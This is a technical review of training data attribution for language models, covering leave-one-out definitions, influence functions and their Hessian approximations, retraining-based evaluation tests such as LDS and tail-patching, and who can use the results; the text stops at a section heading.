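# Tracing language model outputs to training data: cost, faithfulness, and use by non-experts

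## What data attribution measures, and what makes it faithful to the model

Training data attribution, or attribution for short, scores a machine learning model's training examples by how much each one contributed to something the model does. For a language model, the examples are usually passages of text, and the behaviour to be explained is usually an output, such as the answer to a question. Researchers call that output the query, and the number a method gives to one passage for one query is its attribution score. According to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger absolute value means a stronger influence, and the sign shows whether the passage reinforced the behaviour or worked against it. Most methods score whole passages, but some score single tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and others score entire datasets.

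### What would change without the example

A language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. A program feeds the model text and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction of the next token was. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over many batches of text. Each passage changes the parameters slightly, but the final parameters contain no record of which passage caused which change.

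The usual way to define responsibility is to imagine one passage missing. Suppose a developer trained the model again, in the same way, on everything except passage *z*. The leave-one-out effect of *z* on a query *q* is then:

loss on *q* after training without *z* − loss on *q* after training on everything

If the full model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the model trained without *z* gives it 45%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.80. The effect of *z* is about 0.11, and because it is positive, *z* helped. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that the result also depends on the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training data and the random seed. The same passage can therefore have a different influence under a different training procedure.

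Removing a training passage can also change a model's loss without changing the meaning of its answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that states the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model answered "3,475,000 meters" after a passage was removed, the meaning would be the same even if the loss had changed. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", information would be missing. Most people who ask where an answer came from presumably care about changes in meaning, but existing methods measured loss, and Worledge and colleagues knew of none for large language models that measured meaning.

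### Citations and highlighted words

Citing retrieved documents is a different technique that goes by a similar name. Many chatbots search for documents when the user asks a question, add them to the prompt and cite them in the reply, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Worledge and colleagues call the support these citations give a statement corroborative, and the link between a training passage and an output contributive. They note that corroboration does not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same answer equally well if a different model gave it.

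A citation can mislead even about what happened at answer time. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that already has the capital of Germany in its parameters, answers "Berlin", and cites a retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. Up to 57% of citations in the paper's experiment were like this.

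Feature attribution, a related method, identifies the words of the prompt that mattered to the output, taking the trained model as given. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that its mathematics overlaps heavily with that of training data attribution, since both rely on removing things, on gradients and on linear approximations. Testing a training passage by deleting it takes far more computation than testing a word in the prompt that way, because the model has to be trained again rather than just run again.

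### Where the scores come from

A method can draw on retraining, gradients, internal activations or text overlap.

Retraining measures the leave-one-out effect directly, apart from random variation between runs, but requires another training run for every passage tested. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with a model of 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 365 million passages. They ruled out retraining because even one pretraining run is expensive.

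Gradient methods estimate the effect from a single model. If the gradient of a training passage points the same way as the gradient of the query, a training step on that passage also lowers the loss on the query. These methods take a lot of compute because they require a gradient for every passage in the corpus. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) estimates that the most efficient approach based on influence functions, the best-known family of gradient methods, takes about as much compute as pretraining. The gradients can also take a lot of storage. Chang and colleagues kept 87 terabytes of compressed gradients for their corpus.

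Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an output. A passage scores highly when its activations resemble those of the query. Scoring takes one run of the model per passage and no gradient calculation, so it requires considerably less computation than gradient-based methods.

Text overlap takes the least computation because it doesn't use the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a response and the 4.6 trillion tokens on which the model was trained. With a prepared index, it takes about 4.5 seconds per response on a machine without graphics processors. It looks like retrieval-augmented generation on screen, but the search happens after the response is complete and doesn't affect it. A similar method compares passages using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning produced by a separate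 model.

The ranking of training data depends a good deal on which of these methods is used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings based on gradients had a negligible correlation with rankings based on embeddings. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two passages another method would rank higher, an easier task in which guessing is right half the time. Between methods that use different sources of information, accuracy passed 65% only for word overlap paired with embeddings. The paper compared the methods only with each other and did not retrain any models, so it does not show which ranking is right.

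### Computed from the model, or correct about it

"Faithful to the model" can mean that attribution scores come from the model's own gradients or activations rather than an outside measure of similarity. It can also mean that the scores are correct, in that they agree with how the model's behaviour would change if the training data changed. The word is best kept for the second meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the process behind a prediction, and a plausible one as one that people find convincing. Because attribution claims are about training data, retraining is the natural test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers usually justify new methods by their agreement with retraining-based targets.

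Scores computed from a model's own internals may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that when designers describe a model as inherently interpretable, they are making a claim that someone has to check. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in its input. Many researchers read attention weights as explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

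There are specific reasons to doubt attribution methods. The derivation of influence functions assumes a simpler loss surface than neural networks have, and Deng and colleagues report that in deep networks the functions approximate something other than the leave-one-out effect. Similar activations show that the model processes two passages alike, but not that one of them shaped its response to the other. Gradients and activations both come from inside the model, yet Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between the two, so at most one of them can be right about the effect of retraining.

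Chang and colleagues compared ways of finding influential training passages on some 5,400 factual questions. For each question, they retrieved ten passages from the training corpus, gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage separately, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Passages chosen by BM25, a standard word-matching formula that uses nothing from the model, raised it by 0.83% on average. Passages chosen by a basic gradient comparison raised it by only 0.04%, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and so ranked highly. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to equal length and corrected for features common to all the questions, the increase reached 2.11%. A method that uses the model's internals can therefore do worse than one that ignores them, and the result depends heavily on details of the calculation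 that users never see. The extra training step measures what a passage adds to a finished model, which may differ from what the model would have lost if the passage had been left out of training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about a model if its explanations stay the same when someone randomises the model's weights. Text matching fails this test because it ignores the model, so two models that produced the same sentence would get the same matches. It may still pick out influential passages fairly often, as the BM25 result suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given purpose.

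### Why a convincing passage may have had no effect

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system finds ten training documents with the same words, any of which looks like the source. If one had been absent, the model would presumably have learned the same thing from the other nine. The leave-one-out effect of each document could therefore be close to zero even if the ten together mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the matches as having a causal effect on the output.

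Chang and colleagues found the reverse in a separate test on Wikipedia sentences. An extra training step on a sentence that stated the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences their gradient method selected. Many high-scoring passages seem to influence the model by association. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (the model correctly answered Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing from the name. For a query about where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a comedy podcast, which Chang and colleagues considered noise. They may well be right, but a reader who has only the two passages cannot tell a strange influence from an error by the method.

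This is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. They extend the point to studies in which people perform better with explanations than without. Suppose a system highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is right, and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences, such as when a judge reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending.

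### Who wants the result

Non-experts, here meaning people without machine-learning training who have a use for the result, do not all want the same thing from attribution.

Someone who asks a model a question mostly wants to know whether the answer is true. Attribution is only indirect evidence of that, since a false answer may trace back to a false passage. A trustworthy source that supports the answer is better evidence, whether or not it was in the training data. Attribution is more useful to a lawyer with a machine-drafted rental contract. Worledge and colleagues suggest that she may want to know whether the draft borrows from contracts written for another state.

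An auditor wants to find faulty data. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes attribution as a possible way to trace a model's safety failures to specific training content, but notes that most methods scale poorly and often miss relevant examples. Researchers usually test attribution on wrong labels, but other faults also matter in practice. Practitioners interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) mentioned missing data and wrong formats, and most had not heard of attribution.

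An author may want credit or payment for work that shaped an output. Worledge and colleagues stress that attribution for this purpose has to find all the major contributors and give the same result when someone repeats the calculation. Checking legal compliance requires an even stricter standard. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a person can ask a company to remove the influence of their data from a model. Finding no influential passages is weak evidence of removal if the method tends to miss them.

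Many of these people could not use even a perfect method today, because AI companies keep their training data private. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* considers it highly unlikely that governments will force companies to give the public access. Researchers have also given these users little attention. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) finds that the field focuses on technical solutions without a deep understanding of what users need.

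### Three demands that conflict

To be useful, attribution has to be practical to compute, faithful to the model and easy to understand, but improving one of these often worsens another. For example, some studies of influence functions use a word-matching filter to select candidate passages from the corpus, and compute gradients only for those. This saves a great deal of computation. It also means that every passage in the results shares words with the query, so a reader can see why it might be relevant. But the filter removes influential passages that share no words with the query before they can be scored.

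The conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility may ease as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that with more parameters and more training, the passages with the highest influence scores more often stated the fact in question. In their largest model, the ten highest-scoring passages included one that stated the fact for 51.5% of the facts.

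## Deciding what a correct attribution would be, and how to test for it

Checking an attribution score requires first deciding what quantity it should match. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating this target from its approximation a major lesson of recent attribution research. Without that separation, nobody can tell whether two methods disagree because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different things.

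### What to settle before computing a score

To trace a behaviour to training data, a researcher has to express it as a number. For one token, the usual choice is the loss, and for a whole answer it is the total loss over the answer's tokens. For a trait, such as a habit of flattering the user, the researcher can add up the losses on many outputs that show it.

The researcher also has to choose whether to trace the answer the model gave or the one it should have given. When Chang and colleagues asked their model which country Victoria Park is in, it answered the United Kingdom instead of the expected Australia. Scores for "Australia" would show what pushed the model towards the expected answer. Scores for "United Kingdom" led to a passage about the Victoria Park in London, which better explains the reply. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5% of those, the top ten passages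 included one that supported its answer, often because that answer was also acceptable.

The unit of data affects the ranking too. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that gradient methods score a document by its average token loss. It finds that redundant and distracting text worsens the results, and that scoring each token and combining only the highest scores improves them. Chang and colleagues saw a related problem when their model wrongly identified "Présent" as English. One of the top passages was little more than a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was only available in English. They suspect that such repetitions add up to a high score. Some purposes call for a unit larger than a document. For example, an author seeking payment would presumably want a single score for all of their work.

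Developers usually train a language model on a huge general corpus (pretraining) and then on a smaller, more specialised dataset (fine-tuning), and an output can depend on both. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions cannot separate the two stages. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, avoided this problem in one experiment by using only facts that the model got right after fine-tuning but not before. Attribution is also more complicated when a system helps to produce its own later training data, because removing one example changes the examples that follow. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* counts those changes as part of that example's effect.

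The change to the data can be removing a passage, giving it less weight, or adding it again. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny reduction in weight and extrapolate to complete removal. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains that they do this because gradients can describe a gradual change but not an all-or-nothing one. Removal suits questions about responsibility, and addition suits a developer choosing what to train on next.

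### Leave-one-out and group effects

The leave-one-out effect of a group of passages is the rise in the query's loss when training omits the whole group. This effect need not equal the sum of the individual passages' effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows this with four groups of training data, where the behaviour appears only if the data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For example, suppose groups 1 and 2 both state that the largest pyramid is in Giza, groups 3 and 4 both state that Giza is in Egypt, and a model needs both facts to name the country.

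Removing any one group changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out effects are zero. Removing groups 1 and 2 together destroys the answer, but removing groups 1 and 3 does not. Since the four groups play equivalent roles, a reasonable method would give them equal scores, and adding up equal scores predicts the same result for both removals. No set of individual scores can fix this, so the paper proposes predicting the outcome for each combination of groups directly.

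### When randomness hides the effect

Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Some or all of the difference computed by the leave-one-out formula can therefore be due to chance.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how serious this is for image classifiers. They used two training sets small enough to test every image, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 colour images. They trained ten networks on all the data and, for each image, ten more with that image left out, and kept the last five saved versions of every network. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect. By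 convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the colour images. When only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Larger networks gave noisier results. For the digits, with fixed starting parameters, the average rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer one and 0.79 for a vision transformer, a more complex design. These figures may understate the problem, because the calculation treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as separate observations.

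Nguyen and colleagues found that some pairs had a stable effect, and recommend trusting attribution only in such cases. They didn't test language models, where the effect of one passage is probably even harder to detect, because a passage is a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus than one image is of a 150-image dataset.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that leave-one-out is a sound target and is only difficult to measure. They compare the range of models that training could produce with an example to the range it could produce without it, rather than comparing just two models. With enough runs, even a small difference would become visible, but the number needed can be very large. If removing a passage changes the average loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 800 runs with the passage and 800 without it for the difference to reach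 twice its standard error.

The two papers also disagree about how well existing methods perform. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested produced average scores that correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, and say that a low correlation is expected when training is very noisy. Ten runs may have been too few to reveal a real agreement. Both papers use small models and datasets, so the question remains open for language models.

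An example can also matter without changing the average. In a simple regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Even a perfect description of the average may not help someone who wants to explain one answer from one model. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out comes closer to what that person wants to know because it keeps the random choices of the original run fixed.

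### Retraining on random subsets

Since single passages are so hard to measure, many researchers test large groups instead. The most common measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues popularised in the paper that introduced their attribution method, TRAK. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example with half of the examples in each.
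2. Train several models on each subset and average their outputs for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The total is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured output, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
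5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many queries, using the same trained models, and take the average.

Suppose a method scores passages *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Four subsets contain two passages each, and the measured output is the probability of the correct answer.

| Subset | Total score | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, x | 0.9 | 1 | 62% | 1 |
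| w, y | 0.7 | 2 | 48% | 3 |
| w, z | 0.4 | 3 | 51% | 2 |
| y, z | −0.1 | 4 | 30% | 4 |

The method swapped the second and third subsets, so the differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. For *m* subsets, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (m × (m² − 1)), which is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 here.

Four subsets give only weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or higher, so a random guess would do as well one time in six. If a method averaged 0.8 over many subsets and queries, it would be reasonable to trust it to predict which of two random halves of the data would make the model more confident in an answer. That average would not show that 80% of the passages the method returns are correct, or that the highest-ranked passage caused the output. The score also depends only on order, so a method can do well while getting the size of every effect wrong.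 Published scores can be much lower. TRAK, for example, reached 0.355 on a standard set of small colour images when it used 100 independently trained models.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, or 500 models per task. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says that such tests typically require hundreds or thousands of retrainings. That is practical for small classifiers but not for a large language model. Other researchers can reuse the trained models to test new methods, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) provides a public bank of retraining results. The paper also derives corrections for training noise, which makes even a perfect method look worse than it is.

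A more basic weakness is that random halves rarely show what happens when a fact disappears from the data. If ten passages state the same fact, a random half has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of omitting all ten. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which is about image generators, rejects the LDS partly for this reason. In one collection of faces, many attributes, such as eyeglasses, appear in more than half of the images, and the effect of removing images can jump once enough are gone. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked images contain the attribute. This takes far less computation, but it measures only plausibility, since an image can contain eyeglasses without having influenced the output.

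The LDS is also a weak test of the few passages that a user would see. Each half of a large corpus contains millions of passages, so the total score could predict the outcome well even if the top ten were in the wrong order. The LDS doesn't detect changes in variability either, because it uses average outputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that compare whole distributions, and their early results give a different ranking of the data.

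### Removing the top-ranked passages

A more direct test is to remove the passages that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much the behaviour weakens. For comparison, the researcher repeats this with passages chosen by another method, such as word matching.

Park and colleagues tried this with a language model of 300 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on short encyclopedia abstracts. For a set of 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, they removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuned eight new models, and accuracy fell by 34%. It fell by 10% when they removed the abstracts that BM25 selected, and by only 12% when they removed those that the benchmark listed as stating the facts.

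The last result is odd because the models should have had no direct source left for the answers. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from several abstracts, or learn from the form of a sentence. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it infer that a person from Korea is Korean. The benchmark may also contain errors. Whatever the explanation, a list of passages that state a fact does not reliably show which ones the model needed.

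*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests attribution on invented facts. Some of them use new tokens that the researchers add to the model's vocabulary, so the model can only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. The correct attribution is therefore known without leave-one-out retraining, although real facts usually have many more sources.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a variant called the brittleness test, in which the researcher counts how many of the top-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction changes. A small number suggests that the method has found examples the prediction depends on.

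Removal tests take a lot of compute because each new set of removed passages requires new training runs, whereas the LDS can reuse the same models for every query and method. A large fall in performance shows that the removed passages mattered together, but not that each one did. A small fall doesn't show that they were irrelevant, since the model may have learned the same thing from copies that the method missed. Because the test covers only the highest-ranked passages, it gives no information about passages that made the output less likely.

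### Adding one more training step

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can measure the effect of adding a passage instead of removing one. Chang and colleagues did this in their comparison with BM25 and call it a tail-patch test. They train the model for one extra step on a passage, using the same settings as pretraining, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The score is the average rise over the top ten passages for each question and over all questions.

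With 5,415 questions, this comes to 54,150 training steps for each attribution method. Each step uses one passage of at most 2,048 tokens, so the steps cover no more than 111 million tokens, compared with about 320 billion in pretraining. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses a version that needs less compute, training a small model, GPT-2, for one step per query on the top 128 passages together. This version cannot show which of the 128 passages made the difference.

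A tail-patch score can understate a passage's effect during training. If a model learned a fact early and thoroughly, another step on the original source may have little effect. Chang and colleagues suspect that some of their weaker results have a similar cause, because the gradients for very common facts, such as Munich being in Germany, may have become too small by the end of training. The test can also overstate a passage's effect by giving high scores to duplicates that each had little or no effect on their own.

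Using this test to judge gradient methods is also somewhat circular. A small step of ordinary gradient descent on a passage lowers the query's loss by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of the passage's gradient and the query's gradient (the sum of their products, parameter by parameter). A method that ranks passages by this number is therefore close to predicting the test's result. Nguyen and colleagues found that gradient methods correlated considerably with the effect of an additional training step, but not with leave-one-out retraining. The match is far from perfect in practice, as the basic gradient comparison did very badly in Chang and colleagues' tail-patch test. They found it somewhat surprising that rescaling the gradients helped, because the test doesn't limit how much a passage may change the model overall.

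Retraining can show whether the tail-patch test is a reliable shortcut. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks its tail-patch results by removing the top passages chosen by each of four methods and retraining the model from scratch with the same settings. This check is only possible with models small enough to retrain, so using the tail-patch test on larger ones means assuming that the relationship between the two tests still holds.

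For some purposes, the effect of further training may be what matters. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. It also warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A developer choosing new data and an author seeking credit therefore need different tests.

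### When only the finished model is available

Retraining tests require the original training procedure, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish between having the training algorithm, having saved checkpoints from the training run, and having only the final model. They argue that in the third case it isn't clear how anyone could determine what a passage contributed, because that would mean going back in time. They propose measuring sensitivity instead, which is how much the finished model's behaviour depends on whether a passage is present during further training.

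To do this, they continue training the model on all the data, then return to the same starting point and continue without one example. The difference between the two results is the model's sensitivity to that example. They repeat the process with the data in different random orders and take the average:

sensitivity(z, q) = average of [loss on q after further training without z − loss on q after further training on everything]

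Developers often stop training while the loss is still falling, so further training would change the model even if no data were removed. The leave-one-out runs therefore have to be compared with a run that continues training on all the data. This baseline was unreliable for some datasets, so Wei and colleagues used the average of all the leave-one-out runs instead in their main experiments.

They used 100 random orders and, for a text classifier, 50 training examples, for a total of 5,000 runs of further training. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 or 20 orders, so a version with fewer runs is possible. They compared the results with the scores of existing methods. Simple gradient comparisons sometimes agreed well with the results after a little further training, but the agreement faded as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never agreed as well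 as the simple methods did at their best. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tables of numbers.

An auditor who uses this approach can make claims about what affects the model now, but not about who contributed to it. A passage may have taught the model something it now knows so well that leaving the passage out of further training makes no difference. The result also depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should be. Their method still requires the original training data, which many people who download a model can't get.

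## Computing influence from the finished model

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extended them to neural networks.

### Deriving the formula

Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all *n* training examples. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training finds these parameters and that the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The gradient of R is zero at that point because no small change in the parameters lowers the loss.

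The derivation begins by changing the weight of one example, *z*, by a small amount ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on *z*. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average R(θ), so setting ε to −1/n removes *z*.

The parameters then shift by some amount Δ to a new lowest point, where the gradient (written ∇) must be zero again:

∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Since ∇R was zero before the shift, it is now about HΔ. The gradient of the loss on *z* changes a little too, but ε multiplies that change and makes it small enough to ignore. That leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore:

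Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

The last step carries the shift over to the query. A small shift changes the query's loss by about the dot product of the query's gradient and the shift. With ε = −1/n, the estimated leave-one-out effect of *z* on *q* is:

(1/n) × ∇L(q, θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

As with the measured effect, a positive result means that *z* helped.

Multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature in each direction. Removing *z* can move the parameters a long way where the loss surface is nearly flat, but hardly moves them where it is steep, because the other examples constrain them there. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the Hessian on a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise another 7, when many of them actually made it less confident.

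### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each number is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², so training sets θ to the mean, 3. The gradient for each number is θ − z, and the second derivative is always 1, so H = 1. The query is the value 2. Its loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1.

| Number removed | Gradient | Predicted shift in θ | Actual shift in θ | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
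|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.63 |
| 6 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

The formula ranks the three numbers correctly from most helpful to most harmful, but gets the sizes of their effects wrong. One reason is that it leaves out the loss of curvature when a number is removed. Each number contributes a third of the curvature, so removing one makes the actual shift 1.5 times the predicted one. With a million examples, the factor would be only 1.000001.

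The other reason is that the query's loss is also curved. Removing 6 lowers θ from 3 to 1.5, past the query's value of 2, so the loss falls to zero and then rises again. A straight-line estimate misses this reversal. The error could easily mislead someone who ranks examples by the absolute size of their scores, because 6 would come first although its actual effect is the smallest.

Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual effects on larger problems. For a linear classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched the actual effects for the 500 images with the largest predicted influence. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, which breaks the method's assumptions because its loss surface is not bowl-shaped and its training had not finished. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation was still 0.86. However, they retrained the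 network by continuing from its existing parameters for 30,000 steps, and the outcome of this is easier to predict than the outcome of training from scratch.

### Why the Hessian cannot be inverted

A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or 256 million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix takes roughly p³ operations, which would take about 16,000 years on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations per second.

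Even with unlimited computing power, the inverse might not exist. Large neural networks usually have directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and it is impossible to divide by zero. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the predicted shift.

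The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. The table gives the size of the shift for a gradient of 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Curvature | Shift without damping | Shift with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.05 | −20 | 20 |

Damping has little effect in directions of high curvature but a large effect in directions of low curvature. It is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values, so it also changes what the formula estimates. If λ is much larger than the curvature in every direction, the formula divides everything by nearly the same number and ranks training examples almost as a plain dot product of gradients would.

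A fixed λ may also be too small to cancel strongly negative curvature, so many researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. For the losses that language models use, the Gauss-Newton Hessian never has negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

The Hessian is still too large to write out, so Koh and Liang avoided doing so. A program can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and it can approximate H⁻¹∇L(q, θ) through repeated multiplications. It does this once per query, then takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every training example. LiSSA, the most common version of this procedure, often needs thousands of multiplications per query, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence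 Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

### Two small matrices for each layer

Grosse and colleagues used a faster method that approximates the curvature once and reuses it for every query. It builds on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

A language model consists of layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and treats each layer's part separately.

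Within a layer, the gradient for one token has a simple structure. The gradient of the parameter that connects input *i* to output *j* is the value of input *i* multiplied by the gradient at output *j*. The curvature between two parameters is therefore an average of a product of four numbers, two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC assumes that the inputs vary independently of the output gradients, so that the average of the product equals the product of two averages. It then needs only two matrices:

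- A, the average product of every pair of inputs
- S, the average product of every pair of output gradients

The matrices A and S each have 1,000 × 1,000 entries, so K-FAC stores 2 million numbers instead of 10¹². The program arranges the layer's gradient as a matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹, which requires inverting two small matrices (about 2 × 10⁹ operations) instead of one large one (about 10¹⁸).

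The independence assumption is rarely true. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that Grosse and colleagues used, removes part of the resulting error. It uses A and S to compute a million directions in which the layer's parameters can move. K-FAC would estimate the curvature in each direction by multiplying one number from A by one from S. EK-FAC instead measures each curvature directly from the model's gradients and stores it, for a total of 3 million numbers. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured curvature. The direct measurement also accounts for some of the connections between tokens in the same passage, which the first step treats as unrelated.

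After this preparation, each new query takes only a few matrix multiplications. The remaining work is computing a gradient for every training passage, which can take less computation if the gradients are compressed and reused.

### The claim that influence functions are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) made the first serious challenge to influence functions in deep learning in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained networks on the Iris dataset of flower measurements that were small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly instead of approximating it. They then removed training examples one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters to measure each example's actual effect.

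Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, a common setting that penalises large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and predictions were considerably worse for networks with eight layers than for shallow ones. The curvature of the loss rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues think this higher curvature makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

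Approximating the inverse Hessian instead of computing it exactly made only a slight difference in these tests, although the difference grew with depth. A more exact calculation alone would therefore not have made the predictions accurate. Accuracy also varied a lot between test examples, so a good average result does not guarantee a good explanation of any particular output. For a large collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that the retraining results were themselves noisy, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement came from errors in the influence functions. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later returned to the fragility experiments and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to judge influence functions.

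### What question the formula answers

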